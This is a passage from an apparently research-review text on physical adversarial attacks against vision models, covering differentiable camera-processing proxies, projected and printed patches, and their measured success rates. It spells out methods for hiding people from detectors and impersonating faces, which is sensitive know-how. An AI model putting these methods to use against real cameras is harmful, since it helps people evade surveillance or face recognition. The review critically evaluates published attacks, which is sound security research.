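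Effects can mask each other, so the researchers should test combinations of stages as well as removing one stage at a time. Five stages after the RAW image give 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and a computer can produce them all from the same files. Averaging a stage's effect over every possible order of adding the stages would give the denoiser and the encoder equal credit in the stripes example.

Experiments comparing capture effects would need at least two versions of each pattern, one optimised without any camera effects and one optimised with the full capture model. The first would show which stages destroy perturbations that were not designed to survive capture, and the second would show which stages still damage perturbations even when the attacker has optimised for them.

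The experiment would also have to be much larger than most of those in the table. The researchers would need about 390 photographs in each of two separate sets to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in success from 55% to 45% at the usual 5% significance level. Processing the same RAW images in both ways would usually reduce that number. But repeated photographs of one print are not independent trials, so the researchers would need many different patterns as well as many photographs.

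## Learned differentiable models of a real camera

When the ISP is a chip that an attacker can't inspect, the attacker can write an approximate ISP by hand, estimate the gradient from many test pictures, or train a proxy network to imitate the chip.

### Hand-written chains, queries and proxies

A hand-written chain joins simplified versions of the steps that most ISPs share. *A Physically-Grounded Attack and Adaptive Defense Framework for Real-World Low-Light Image Enhancement* (2026) generates dark, noisy pictures with the chain

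$$I=\Gamma\big(M\,(D(z)\odot g)\big)$$

Here *z* is a RAW image with simulated noise, *D* is bilinear demosaicing, *g* holds the white-balance gains, *M* is the colour matrix and Γ is the tone curve. An attacker can differentiate every step, and a few photographs of a colour chart are enough to estimate *g* and *M*. The errors come from whatever the chain omits, such as the Myriad 2's denoising filters. If the chain omits these filters, the optimised attack relies on fine detail that the real filters remove before the image reaches the network.

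Queries avoid this problem because they use the camera itself. The attacker changes one value of the pattern by a small amount *s*, takes a new picture and sees how the loss changes:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial p_j}\approx\frac{L(p+s\,e_j)-L(p)}{s}$$

where *e*ⱼ is 1 for the value in question and 0 for all others. Huang and Ling (2020), in *SPAA*, attacked classifiers by projecting faint patterns onto objects. They point out that a colour pattern of 256 by 256 pixels needs 196,608 captures for a single gradient step. Their own equipment took 500 pictures in three minutes, and at that speed one step would last about 20 hours.

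Changing all the values at once, in random directions, takes fewer queries but gives a less accurate estimate of the gradient. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. With 1,500 random directions, the cosine between the estimated gradient and the true one is only about √(1,500/150,528), or 0.1, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 an unrelated one. Sensor noise adds further error. An attack can make progress with such estimates, but it needs many. Phan and colleagues estimate that an attack needs a few thousand queries per image, and their set-up took three seconds to capture and process each query. With 3,000 queries, one image would take two and a half hours and their 1,000 test images more than three months.

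An attacker who knows the classifier still has to estimate the derivatives of the ISP, which form a large matrix with a row for every output value and a column for every input value.

To build a proxy, the attacker collects pairs of inputs and outputs from the camera once and trains a network on them. The attacker can then compute as many gradients as needed without the camera. Phan and colleagues used 4,200 images for training and 500 for validation. At three seconds each, capturing these images takes about four hours.

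| Method | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written chain | Few or no captures | Omits steps that the manufacturer keeps secret |
| Queries to the real camera | Thousands of captures for each image | Noisy gradients that point only roughly the right way |
| Proxy network | Hundreds or thousands of captures for each camera, plus training | Plausible pictures with gradients that may be wrong |

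An attacker can also mix the methods. *ReconfigISP* (2021), which searches for the best combination of ISP steps, keeps the steps that are already differentiable and trains a separate proxy for each of the others. This requires access to each step on its own, which a sealed chip does not allow. An attacker can still write the known steps by hand and train a neural network to imitate the rest, as Liu and colleagues did when they added a JPEG layer to their model of a social network's processing.

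### From tuning an ISP to attacking it

Proxies for camera chips began as a tool for engineers. An ISP has settings, such as the strength of denoising and sharpening, that experts traditionally adjust by hand. In *Hyperparameter Optimization in Black-box Image Processing Using Differentiable Proxies* (2019), Tseng, Yu and colleagues automated this. They trained a network to predict the ISP's output from a RAW image and the settings. Then they froze the network and used its gradients to find settings that improved the picture or helped a detector. An engineer could copy these settings to the real ISP.

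Phan and colleagues adapted this proxy to find the gradient with respect to the image instead of the settings. This is a much harder task for the network, because an ISP has perhaps a few dozen settings, while a RAW image from their camera has 2.3 million values, and the attack uses the derivative with respect to each one.

Their proxy starts with a fixed layer of bilinear demosaicing, which they found made training more stable and accurate. The rest is a U-Net, a network that shrinks the image in several steps, enlarges it again, and passes fine detail directly from the shrinking half to the enlarging half. This one shrinks the image three times, starting with 32 feature channels and doubling the number at each step. Training minimises the average absolute difference, or L1 loss, between the output of the real ISP *h* and that of the proxy *h̃*:

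$$L_{\text{proxy}}=\frac{1}{N d}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\lVert h(x_i)-\tilde h(x_i)\big\rVert_1$$

where *N* is the number of RAW images and *d* the number of pixels in each. Tseng and colleagues had also used a perceptual loss, which compares images by the features that another network extracts from them, but Phan and colleagues dropped it.

A U-Net of this kind computes each output pixel from a limited neighbourhood, so it cannot reproduce a setting that the ISP derives from the whole frame, such as automatic white balance. *ReconfigISP* handles such steps by feeding statistics of the whole image to the proxy as an extra input.

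### Why an accurate picture can come with a wrong gradient

The L1 loss compares pictures, but the attack uses slopes. Suppose that an ISP passes small changes in a pixel straight through, so the true slope is 1. A proxy whose error swings between +1 and −1 level, completing one cycle for every 6 levels of input, gives

$$\tilde h(x)=x+\sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi x}{6}\right),\qquad \frac{d\tilde h}{dx}=1+\frac{2\pi}{6}\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi x}{6}\right)$$

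An error of one level is too small to notice, but the slope varies between −0.05 and 2.05, so the attacker would conclude that changing the pixel has almost no effect at some brightness levels and about twice its real effect at others.

The choice of training images causes a second problem. Ordinary photographs rarely contain faint, regular stripes in a flat area, so the average loss hardly changes if the proxy keeps stripes that the chip erases. The attack searches for any pattern that raises the classifier's error through the proxy, and is therefore likely to find patterns that work only through the proxy.

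Phan and colleagues found that their original proxy's outputs looked much like the real ISP's, but perturbations computed through it often failed on the hardware. In one example, an attack meant to change the label to "Shetland" failed when they computed the perturbation with the original proxy and succeeded when they used the retrained proxy.

### Retraining near the attacked images

The repair is to show the proxy the kind of image that the attack will produce:

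1. Take an image that the attacker wants to perturb and choose a random wrong label and a random perturbation size.
2. Compute a perturbation for that label through the current proxy and the classifier, using PGD.
3. Run the perturbed RAW image through the real ISP and record the output.
4. Repeat this several times for every image, then continue training the proxy on the new pairs at a low learning rate.

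Phan and colleagues call the result a local proxy, since it only has to be accurate near the images under attack. The pairs improve the gradient because they measure how the output changes under the perturbation, which photographs of unrelated scenes do not constrain. Suppose the proxy is within η levels of the real ISP for both an image and its perturbed version, and the real output changes by Δ levels between the two. The proxy's average slope along that perturbation then differs from the true slope by at most a fraction 2η/Δ. For an error of 1 level and a change of 16 levels, this bound is 12.5%.

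Retraining the proxy raised the attack's success rate on both hardware ISPs by more than 12 percentage points at every perturbation size tested. For up to 90% of the images, the classifier's confidence with the retrained proxy was within 0.1 of its confidence with the real chip.

Another option would be BPDA, which would use the real ISP in the forward pass and the proxy only in the backward pass. A 30-step attack would then need 30 captures per image, which would take 90 seconds at three seconds each. The loss would be exact at every step, but BPDA would not correct errors in the proxy's gradients, so it would probably work best combined with retraining.

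### Fooling one ISP and sparing the others

With local proxies for several ISPs, Phan and colleagues could also look for perturbations that work behind only one of them. For a RAW image *x*, a perturbation δ and a chosen label *t*, they minimised

$$\mathcal L\big(\hat f(x+\delta),\,t\big)+\sum_{i=1}^{T}\lambda_i\,\mathcal L\big(\hat f_i(x+\delta),\,f_i(x)\big),\qquad \lambda_i=1$$

where *f̂* is the classifier behind the proxy of the ISP under attack, and *f̂*ᵢ is the same classifier behind the proxy of another ISP. The loss ℒ is the cross-entropy, which is small when the classifier's probabilities match the desired ones. The first term pulls the attacked camera towards the label *t*. The second keeps every other camera's probabilities close to *f*ᵢ(*x*), its output for the unperturbed image. Perturbations computed through the original proxies rarely met all these demands at once, even when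 they were large.

The team tested two hardware ISPs, the Myriad 2 and the Mali-C71, and two software ones. One software ISP only balances colours and demosaics, and the other also applies the bilateral filter. The classifier was a ResNet-101 they had fine-tuned on ISP outputs. They photographed ImageNet pictures on a monitor to obtain RAW images, and allowed the perturbation to change each RAW value by up to 2,000 on a scale of 65,535, or 3%. On the standard tone curve, that is about 9 levels of 255 at mid-grey and more than 20 in dark areas.

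The table shows the results of using the first term alone, without trying to spare any camera. The figures in bold are the share of images that received the chosen label after processing by the attacked ISP. The other figures are the share that a pipeline with a different ISP misclassified in any way.

| Attack computed for | Myriad 2 | Mali-C71 | Demosaicing and bilateral filter | Demosaicing only |
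|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myriad 2 | **93.5%** | 28.4% | 31.3% | 39.7% |
| Mali-C71 | 34.3% | **94.4%** | 14.5% | 18.7% |
| Demosaicing and bilateral filter | 29.8% | 18.9% | **97.3%** | 94.3% |
| Demosaicing only | 25.2% | 23.3% | 40.4% | **98.2%** |

Adding the second term hardly reduced success on the intended ISP, which was 92.2% for the Myriad 2, 93.8% for the Mali-C71 and unchanged for the software ISPs. Error rates with the other hardware ISPs fell to 4.2–4.8%, and those with the software ISPs fell to zero. A rate of zero implies that the team counted only images that the other pipelines had recognised before the attack.

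On a stricter measure, an attack succeeds only if the intended pipeline gives the chosen label and all the others keep their label and stay within 0.15 of their original confidence. Attacks met this standard for 87.6% of images with the Myriad 2, 88.9% with the Mali-C71, and 91% to 92% with the software ISPs.

Attacks on the hardware ISPs consistently did slightly worse, by about four percentage points. An attacker can differentiate the software ISPs exactly, so this gap roughly measures how much the remaining errors in the proxies weaken the attack.

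### What transfers from one ISP to another

Perturbations computed through the bilateral filter still caused errors without it in 94.3% of cases, while those computed without the filter caused errors through it in 40.4%. This makes sense because the filter removes only faint, fine detail, which a pattern optimised without it may depend on. A pattern that works through the filter does not need that detail, so it loses nothing when the filter is removed.

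The filter had a surprisingly large effect, given that it blurs over only a pixel or two and software scaled the pictures down to 224 by 224 pixels before they reached the classifier. A possible explanation is that the software sampled single pixels instead of averaging them.

The hardware results do not support always simulating a denoiser when the attacker does not know the camera. Compared with simulating demosaicing alone, adding the denoiser raised the error rate on the Myriad 2 from 25.2% to 29.8% but lowered it on the Mali-C71 from 23.3% to 18.9%. The asymmetry between the two software ISPs arises because one is the other with a step added. The chips differ from both in many more ways, including tone mapping and sharpening.

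Even the rates of 14% to 40% may overstate the effect of the optimised pattern, because Phan and colleagues do not report how often random noise of the same size makes the classifier err.

Phan and colleagues call these "physical ISP attacks", but they used software to add the perturbation to a RAW image that the camera had already taken. The perturbation did not pass through a lens or gain any sensor noise of its own, and the optimiser worked with the exact noise already in the file. A real attacker would need access to the data between the sensor and the ISP. The experiment shows that a proxy can predict how a chip's processing affects a faint perturbation, but it does not test whether a pattern on an object would survive being photographed.

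### Attacks on a lens

In a second experiment, the perturbation did pass through a camera. The monitor displayed the perturbed picture, and the proxy modelled every step from the displayed image to the ISP's output. The team compared two lenses with the Mali-C71, a commercial Fujinon lens and a Cooke triplet, which is a simple three-element design that they had made from acrylic. The limit on the perturbation was 8% of the display's range, or about 20 levels, to allow for the lens weakening the pattern.

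Without the term that limits errors through the other lens, the attacks succeeded in 96.7% of cases on the Fujinon and 95.9% on the triplet, and caused errors through the other lens in 41.4% and 34.3% of cases. With the term, about 90% succeeded and fewer than 10% caused errors through the other lens. On the strict measure, the success rates were 82.6% and 83.9%.

The perturbations for each lens had a distinctive texture, and Phan and colleagues suggest that they exploit the range of detail that the lens transmits best. If one lens keeps 50% of the contrast of some stripes and the other keeps 10%, the stripes have five times as much contrast through the first. But the lenses also differ in focal length (12.5 and 25 millimetres). Unless the team moved the camera, the picture was twice as large on the sensor through the triplet, and the attack may have exploited this difference in size instead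 of the difference in transmitted detail.

On the triplet, perturbations computed through the proxy produced the chosen label in up to 95% of cases, compared with 0.1% for perturbations of the same size that ignored the camera. This is the largest effect of a capture model in any of these experiments, but the baseline was very weak. It did not include ordinary EOT, which might have closed part of the gap. The camera also stood on a tripod in front of the monitor, so the proxy could learn the exact alignment between display and sensor, which would not be fixed for a camera in a passing car.

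### A learned model of printing and photography

In 2019 Jan, Messou and colleagues, in *Connecting the Digital and Physical World*, trained a network on 200 pictures and photographs of their prints. It learned to turn a digital picture into a simulated photograph, partly by trying to fool a second network that told simulated photographs from real ones. They then perturbed 102 other pictures to make the classifier Inception-V3 choose the label it considered least likely, with a limit of 30 levels, and printed and photographed the results:

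| Method | Chosen label, seen from the front |
|---|---|
| Iterative attack without transformations | 0% |
| EOT on the original picture | 78% |
| EOT on a simulated photograph | 91% |
| EOT on a real photograph of the print | 84% |

At 45 degrees, the success rate was 62% with the simulated photograph and 33% with EOT alone. The method also worked with a different phone (90%) and a different printer (97%).

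Jan and colleagues ran the clean picture through their network once, computed a perturbation for the resulting image, added it to that image and printed the result. Unlike with a usual capture model, no gradient passed through the network, so the optimisation did not account for how printing and photography would change the perturbation.

The benefit must therefore come from the altered starting picture. Jan and colleagues reason that most of the loss from printing happens the first time, so a picture that already has this loss will change less when printed. Their measurements support this only in part. Structural similarity to the original fell most in the first round of printing and photography, but the squared error grew almost as much in the second and third rounds as in the first.

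They also suggest that the simulated photographs had lost features of the original object, which would make them easier to attack and explain why they worked better than real photographs. It also makes the comparison with EOT uneven. One round of printing and photography changed a typical pixel by about 42 levels, more than the perturbation's limit of 30, which did not count this change. Running EOT on a slightly blurred picture would show whether any loss of detail has the same effect.

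### Projectors and learned scenes

Projectors suit learned models because the attacker can display hundreds of training patterns without printing anything. For each scene, Huang and Ling trained a network on 500 pairs of projected patterns and photographs. One part learns how the pattern bends over the object, and another learns how the surface, the room light and the camera change the pattern's colours. Training took six and a half minutes on three graphics cards. The attack then passes gradients through this network to the projected pattern.

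They compared it with a two-step method trained on the same 500 pairs, which first computes a perturbation for the photograph and then uses a network to predict the pattern that would produce it. Over 13 scenes and ten chosen labels, with perturbations of similar size, the two-step method succeeded in 20% to 41% of cases, depending on the classifier, and theirs in 68% to 92%. In one example, the two-step method placed part of its perturbation in a shadow, where the projector's light could not reach. Including a capture model in the optimisation rules out perturbations that the projector cannot produce.

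A query-based method never produced the chosen label, but it could change only the colour and position of one square, so its failure is weak evidence against query-based methods in general.

Huang and Ling's network was not especially accurate. Its average error on colourful test patterns was 10.5, on a measure by which the successful perturbations scored between 6 and 12. The error was probably smaller for faint patterns, but the result is still the reverse of what happened with the first ISP proxy. An error that stays the same when the pattern changes makes the predicted picture less accurate but does not affect the gradient.

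*CAPAA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reused this network to compute one pattern against three classifiers at once. It concentrated the perturbation on the areas that matter most to the classifiers, so that the pattern would still work if the camera moved slightly. But the network still represented the scene from a single viewpoint.

Han, Deng and Huang (2026), in *VIPA*, replaced it with a three-dimensional model of the scene, made of many small, flat, semi-transparent patches with a colour and a roughness. The light reaching the surface, the light leaving it and the recorded picture are

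$$L_{\text{in}}=\kappa*\big(G\,x^{\gamma_p}\big),\qquad L_{\text{out}}=f\,L_{\text{in}}\cos\theta,\qquad \hat I=\mathrm{clamp}\big((L_{\text{out}}+L_{\text{amb}})^{1/\gamma_c},\,0,\,1\big)$$

where *x* is the projected pattern, κ the projector's blur, *G* its power and γ_p its tone curve. The surface reflects a share *f* of the light, which arrives at an angle θ. *L*_amb is the remaining light in the scene, and γ_c describes the camera's tone curve. The equations are hand-written, but training on photographs from 18 viewpoints sets the properties of the scene and the projector. This takes about 15 minutes for each scene on a laptop, and the attack another 30 to 45.

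Han and colleagues photographed five scenes from 20 new viewpoints each and tested three classifiers:

| Attack | Any wrong label | Chosen label |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and Ling | 58.3% | 7.2% |
| Li and colleagues | 56.9% | 18.8% |
| Han and colleagues | 74.9% | 32.0% |

The middle column is harder to interpret because the success formula also counts viewpoints where the classifier would have been wrong without any attack, so the chosen labels are better evidence.

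Much of the improvement seems to come from optimising over several viewpoints. In three further scenes, Han and colleagues varied the number of viewpoints in the optimisation and kept the model of the scene the same. With one viewpoint, 50.7% of the attempts produced a wrong label and 10.2% produced the chosen label. With 18 viewpoints, these rates rose to 90.9% and 51.5%, although the perturbations also became slightly stronger. Unlike a network trained on one camera position, the three-dimensional model can supply these viewpoints.

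The model treats the camera as little more than a tone curve followed by clipping, with no mosaic, sensor noise, denoising or compression. That was enough for faint patterns projected indoors onto a still object and captured with a good camera. The method fails if the object moves even slightly, because the projected pattern no longer lines up with it. It also has trouble with dark surfaces and complicated shapes such as a potted plant. Han and colleagues list the camera positions for one scene, and all 20 were between 63 and 75 centimetres away, so that test varied the angle but hardly changed the distance.

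Other attacks include a simulated ISP in the optimisation. Zhao and colleagues name ProjAttacker, which also uses a projector, and a camera-agnostic patch meant to work across different devices. They also point to a risk in cameras whose ISP is a neural network. The Neural Invisibility Cloak attack poisons the ISP's training data so that the ISP erases chosen objects from the picture, which requires no adversarial pattern optimised through a proxy.

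## Whether modelling the camera closes the digital-to-physical gap

Few studies have optimised patterns with and without a capture model and then photographed both under the same conditions. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* notes that published physical tests often present isolated successes, which give little idea of when a patch fails.

The most complete comparison concerns the Camera-Agnostic Patch, which Wei and colleagues used to hide people from a detector. Simulating the camera's image processing raised the patch's success rate in real photographs from 70% to 96% when the optimiser searched for the camera settings that harmed the patch most. Random settings made no clear difference. It is less certain that the patch improved because it copes better with cameras.

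### How the Camera-Agnostic Patch works

Wei and colleagues trained a U-Net to imitate an open-source ISP simulator that is not differentiable. They used the simulator and photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, to produce 2,270 training pairs. The network takes six ISP settings as extra inputs, so its output is differentiable with respect to both the picture and the settings.

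*Supplementary Material for ProjAttacker* (2025) lists the settings of what appears to be the same proxy, used in a later attack by some of the same researchers: brightness and contrast, hue and saturation, gamma, the colour matrix and the strengths of two denoising filters. Gamma ranges from 0.4 to 2.0. If the simulator uses it as an exponent, a pixel at half brightness can come out between 25% and 76%. *AdvScene* draws gamma between 0.8 and 1.2, which would give 44% to 57%.

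The optimisation is a contest between the patch *p* and the settings θ:

$$\min_{p}\;\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,g}\Big[L\big(f(g(\tilde h_{\theta}(p),\,x))\big)\Big]$$

The proxy *h̃*_θ processes the patch, and *g* pastes the result onto a person in the scene *x*. The loss *L* is small when the detector *f* misses that person. For 20 steps, the optimiser holds the settings fixed and changes the patch to lower *L*. For the next 20, it holds the patch fixed and changes the settings to raise *L*. Ordinary EOT would average *L* over random settings instead of maximising it.

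For comparison, Wei and colleagues optimised one patch without the proxy and another with random settings. One person then carried each patch in front of the cameras while another stood nearby without one. In each of four sessions, the team took five photographs of each patch with each of six devices, or 120 per patch. The table gives the attack success rate in per cent against YOLOv5:

| Version | Sony | Canon | iPhone | Redmi | Huawei | Samsung | Mean |
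|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ISP model | 55 | 70 | 60 | 75 | 85 | 75 | 70.0 |
| Random ISP settings | 75 | 65 | 70 | 70 | 80 | 50 | 68.3 |
| Worst-case ISP settings | 95 | 95 | 100 | 90 | 100 | 95 | 95.8 |

Older patches did much worse. AdvPatch averaged 17.5%, and T-SEA, a patch from 2023, succeeded in only one of its 120 photographs. A patch of random noise never succeeded.

### Random and worst-case settings

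Training on random camera settings (EOT) and training on the worst-case setting can select different patches. Suppose one patch works in 95% of cases at nine out of ten camera settings and in 5% at the tenth, while another works in 80% at all ten. EOT would select the first patch because its average is higher (86% against 80%), while worst-case training would select the second because its lowest rate is higher (80% against 5%). If the real camera matches the tenth setting, the first patch fails in 95% of cases.

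Random draws also rarely reach the most harmful combinations of settings. If a patch fails only when three of the six settings are each in the worst tenth of their range, about one draw in 1,000 produces the failure, so it has very little effect on the optimisation. A gradient search can move all six settings towards the failure together.

But six ordinary cameras should also rarely combine three extreme settings. The worst-case patch may have done better because the print, light and camera together changed it in a way near the edge of the proxy's range. Worst-case training may also simply produce a stronger patch.

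The digital results support the idea of a stronger patch. With no simulated ISP in the test, the detector's average precision was 85.0% on images without a patch. It fell to 52.8% with the patch optimised without the proxy, 45.5% with the random-settings patch and 37.7% with the worst-case patch. The patch optimised without the proxy reduced precision the least, even though it was optimised for exactly these conditions.

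Huang and Ling also found that stronger attacks survive capture better. The digital attack they adapted for comparison normally stops as soon as the classifier errs, and such perturbations failed after real projection and capture, so they required the classifier to give the wrong label with at least 90% confidence in simulation. With their own method, raising the minimum perturbation size from 5 to 11 increased the success rate of targeted attacks on Inception v3 from 42% to 77%. An attack can therefore succeed more often after capture if it fools the classifier by a wider margin, even without a better model of the camera.

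The result for random settings is too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit. The two weaker patches succeeded in 84 and 82 of 120 photographs. Even if the photographs were independent, these counts would be compatible with random settings raising the success rate by up to 10 percentage points or lowering it by up to 13. Photographs from the same session were probably similar, which widens the range.

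The 26-point advantage of worst-case settings is too large to be explained by chance variation between photographs alone. But Wei and colleagues photographed only one patch per version, and optimising from a different random start usually gives a different patch, which may work better or worse. Testing several patches per version would show how much of the advantage comes from the method.

The results also do not establish that the worst-case patch depends less on the camera than the two weaker patches do. If a patch had a true success rate of 70% on every device, the rates measured from 20 photographs per device would typically span about 26 percentage points by chance. The measured rates for each weaker patch spanned 30 points. Those for the worst-case patch spanned 10, about what chance would produce at its higher success rate.

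### The effect of JPEG compression

Wei and colleagues also tested JPEG compression as a defence by applying it to the photographs before detection. It lowered the worst-case patch's success rate from 95.8% to 93.3%, but raised the rate from 70.0% to 90.8% for the patch trained without the proxy and from 68.3% to 89.2% for the one trained with random settings. The advantage of worst-case training over the other versions therefore shrank from about 26 percentage points to between 2 and 4.

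In the digital tests, the same defence changed the detector's average precision by less than one percentage point, with or without a patch. The results may differ because the weaker patches had often reduced the detector's confidence to just above the threshold for drawing a box, so a small further disturbance would be enough to remove the box. Compression may also have made people in these photographs harder to detect, regardless of the patch. The detection rate for the person without a patch would distinguish between the two explanations.

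For an attacker, the benefit of the ISP model may therefore depend on what happens to the picture afterwards. Against a surveillance camera that compresses its video heavily, a patch optimised without the model might work almost as well.

### What the simulated ISP does and leaves out

Wei and colleagues digitally tested eight adversarial patches with four ISP settings, and in 31 of the 32 combinations the attack success rate was higher than without the ISP. AdvPatch's rate, for example, rose from 19.7% to between 22.9% and 38.3%. These results mostly contradict their argument that a camera's ISP naturally weakens attacks.

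Some of this increase is unrelated to the adversarial patterns, because the success rate of random noise also rose, from 7.3% to as much as 14.9%. But AdvPatch gained up to 19 percentage points and random noise at most 8, so some settings probably strengthened the pattern. Other settings may still weaken it, and worst-case training searches for those. The results from the four tested settings contradict only the claim that ISPs generally weaken patches.

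The proxy also processes only the patch, before *g* pastes it into a finished photograph. A real camera's ISP processes the whole picture, after distance has shrunk the patch. This matters most for denoising. The patch file is 300 pixels wide, but on a person 300 pixels tall the patch is only 60 pixels wide, so a filter that smooths over five pixels of the file affects only about one pixel of the picture. A real camera's filter smooths over several pixels of the shrunken patch and removes much more of its detail. In effect, the proxy mainly varies colour, brightness and contrast.

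It also takes finished colour pictures as input, so it includes no RAW image and no demosaicing. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that it omits exposure time, aperture and ISO, and consider a complete differentiable camera simulator challenging to build. Chen and colleagues have since built one that includes these three settings, but they tested it on reconstructing scenes, not on attacks.

The study cannot measure the digital-to-physical gap, because its digital and physical tests count success differently. The digital test accepts boxes with a confidence as low as 0.001, but requires them to match the person's true outline fairly well. The physical test seems to use a confidence threshold of about 0.25, and counts the person as detected even if the box covers only half of the body. The worst-case patch therefore scores 54% digitally and 96% physically, while T-SEA, which makes the detector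 draw many misplaced boxes, falls from 44.5% digitally to 0.8% physically. The three versions can still be compared within each test.

### Simulating blur and darkening

In *We Can Always Catch You* (2021), a much simpler model of printing and photography helped Liang, Li and Huang test their defence against patches. The defence finds the pixels that contribute most to the label "person" and turns the top 15% grey, because these pixels often belong to the patch. It exposed 46 of 50 people whom patches had hidden from the detector YOLO.

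They then tried to defeat the defence by adjusting the patches so that their pixels contributed less to the label. One adjusted patch worked as a file but failed after printing. Liang and colleagues blamed fine texture that a printer or camera cannot reproduce, and found that prints were about 30 levels darker on average than the digital patches. They added a test to the procedure:

1. Adjust the patch to avoid the defence.
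2. Blur a copy with a kernel of size 2 and subtract 30 from each colour channel.
3. Check whether the blurred, darkened copy still hides the person and evades the defence.
4. If it does not, continue adjusting the original.

The resulting patch worked when printed. The simulation is used only to decide when to stop, so it doesn't need to be differentiable. An attacker could use a real ISP or video encoder in the same way, to reject patterns that would not survive it.

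The physical evidence consists of example photographs, with no success rate. Liang and colleagues report that 28 of 50 adjusted patches evaded the defence, but that test was digital. They also introduced blur and darkening together. Blur probably mattered more, since shifting every pixel value by the same amount did little harm to the patches in Shao's tests.

### Projected patterns on faces

Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *ProjAttacker*, projected adversarial patterns onto faces to make a face-recognition system take one person for another. They model the light and the camera separately. For the light, they combine the spectrum of the projector, *S*_P, with that of sunlight, *S*_N, and the share of each wavelength λ that skin reflects, ρ. In outline, the colour values are

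$$C_k=\int\big(S_P(\lambda)+S_N(\lambda)\big)\,\rho(\lambda)\,\sigma_k(\lambda)\,d\lambda,\qquad k=1,2,3$$

where the σ_k are standard functions for human colour vision. After conversion to red, green and blue, the result goes through the ISP proxy with its six settings.

Unlike simple brightness changes, the light model accounts for skin reflecting some of the projector's colours much better than others. But the σ_k describe an average human observer, and a camera's colour filters respond differently. The proxy cannot fully correct this, because two spectra that look identical to a person may look different to a camera. Liu and colleagues also use a reflectance curve for Asian skin, so the predicted colours would be less accurate for people with much lighter or darker skin.

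They ran 50 physical tests to check for misalignment between the pattern and the face, and found it negligible. These tests do not measure the benefit of the ISP proxy.

In *Device-aware Optical Adversarial Attack for a Portable Projector-camera System*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) adapted a similar attack to the resolution and colours of the equipment. Scores for how closely the attacker's face matches the victim's fell by an average of 14% from digital to physical attacks. This loss is small, but it is what remained after the adaptation, so it doesn't show how much the adaptation recovered.

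### Optimising in the physical scene

An attacker can also use a real camera instead of simulating one. Biton and colleagues projected a patch onto an object, photographed it, used the photograph to update the patch and projected the new version. Gradients cannot pass through a real projector and camera, so the update has to rely on a substitute for both devices. The method therefore resembles BPDA, with the physical scene as the forward pass.

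In one test, they attacked three detectors with a patch on a potted plant. The table gives each detector's confidence that the plant was there:

| Detector | No patch | Digital patch, pasted in | Digital patch, printed | Patch optimised with the projector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| RetinaNet | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| SSD | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.41 |

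The printed patch had practically no effect, but the projected one worked better than the digital patch did in simulation. Closing the gap would only bring physical success up to the digital level, so something else must have helped the projected patch.

The projector's light is a likely reason. It spilled onto the surroundings, and across these and related tests the projected patches changed the picture about four times as much as the printed ones. Comparing against a digitally optimised patch shown through the same projector would separate the effect of the light from that of the optimisation. Projecting a random pattern would show the effect of the light alone.

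Biton and colleagues' tests of the projector fit this explanation. Over 81 runs with a model car, the median loss of confidence was 30% with a 6,000-lumen projector, 9% with a 3,000-lumen one and 7% with an 1,800-lumen one, although this trend was not statistically significant. The median loss with the patch was also much larger at 1.5 metres (77%) than at 0.5 metres (less than 1%). Beyond 1.5 metres the detector did not find the car even without a patch, so a slight disturbance may have been enough to make it fail at 1.5 metres.

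Outdoors, the method reduced a detector's confidence in a parked car from 0.95 to zero and in a stop sign from 0.95 to 0.39. Confidence fluctuated during optimisation because the scene changed between photographs. The object must stay still, and the attacker needs a clear view of it throughout.

### Null results and competing explanations

Making a simulation more realistic does not always change the result in the expected direction. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* tested patches for images taken from almost directly overhead, comparing patches limited to the colours that a real printer had produced with patches that could use any colour. The limit should weaken an attack in simulation, and it clearly did on two of four object detectors. But on three of six segmentation networks, the printable patches were clearly stronger.

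The physical test detected no successful transfer, which puts the true success rate below 13.3% with 95% confidence, the bound that 21 independent trials without a success would give. The simulated success rate was also below 13.3%, so the test could not establish a gap between simulated and physical success. In the detector tests, placing any object of that size on the target, whatever its pattern, produced most of the apparent success.

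*AdvScene* simulates many camera effects in its standard optimisation, such as random blur, noise, JPEG compression at qualities from 30 to 100 and reduced resolution. Viewed from the front, its printed patches still lost more than half of their success beyond 3 metres, so simulating random camera effects doesn't guarantee success at a distance. There are no photographs of patches optimised without these effects, so it is unclear how much the effects helped.

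Viewpoint can matter more than the details of the camera. *VIPA* uses a simple camera model, but its rate of success in producing a chosen label rose steadily, and fivefold overall, as the number of viewpoints increased from one to 18. The rate was 21% with five viewpoints, 29% with nine and 39% with 12. The perturbation also got stronger, but probably not by enough to explain the rise.

### Separating the camera from printing and lighting

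In the Camera-Agnostic Patch experiment, the improvement could come from robustness to printing rather than to the camera. Printing makes colours paler and changes their brightness, and so do several of the proxy's settings. A patch that still works under the worst combination of contrast, saturation and gamma should also work when printed poorly, even if no camera applies those settings. This approach may work less well for coloured light, since Schack and colleagues found that digital colour changes reproduced its effect poorly.

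*TRAP* fits one colour correction to all these effects together, so an attacker who can examine the scene beforehand does not need to separate them. This is practical for a patch on a table in front of a robot with a fixed camera, but a different lamp or camera would probably require a new correction.

Showing the patch on a screen removes the printing step. *From Pixels to Reality* (2026) uses phone screens to attack face-recognition systems, including a commercial camera. One version drops the usual penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels, on the grounds that smoothness matters less without printing. But smoothness also protects a pattern against lens blur, denoising and compression, so the penalty may still be useful when the camera is far away or of poor quality.

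Screens could also help to explain the 26-point advantage of the worst-case version of the Camera-Agnostic Patch. Researchers could show all three versions on a colour-calibrated screen and photograph them with the same six devices, keeping the screen far enough away or slightly out of focus to prevent moiré. If the advantage remained, printing could not be the main reason for it. If it disappeared, resistance to the printer would be the likelier explanation.

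Running the same RAW photographs through several ISPs, as proposed earlier, would isolate the effect of the camera's processing. If the worst-case patch resists differences between ISPs, its success should vary less across them than that of the patch optimised without the proxy.

### Lessons for defenders

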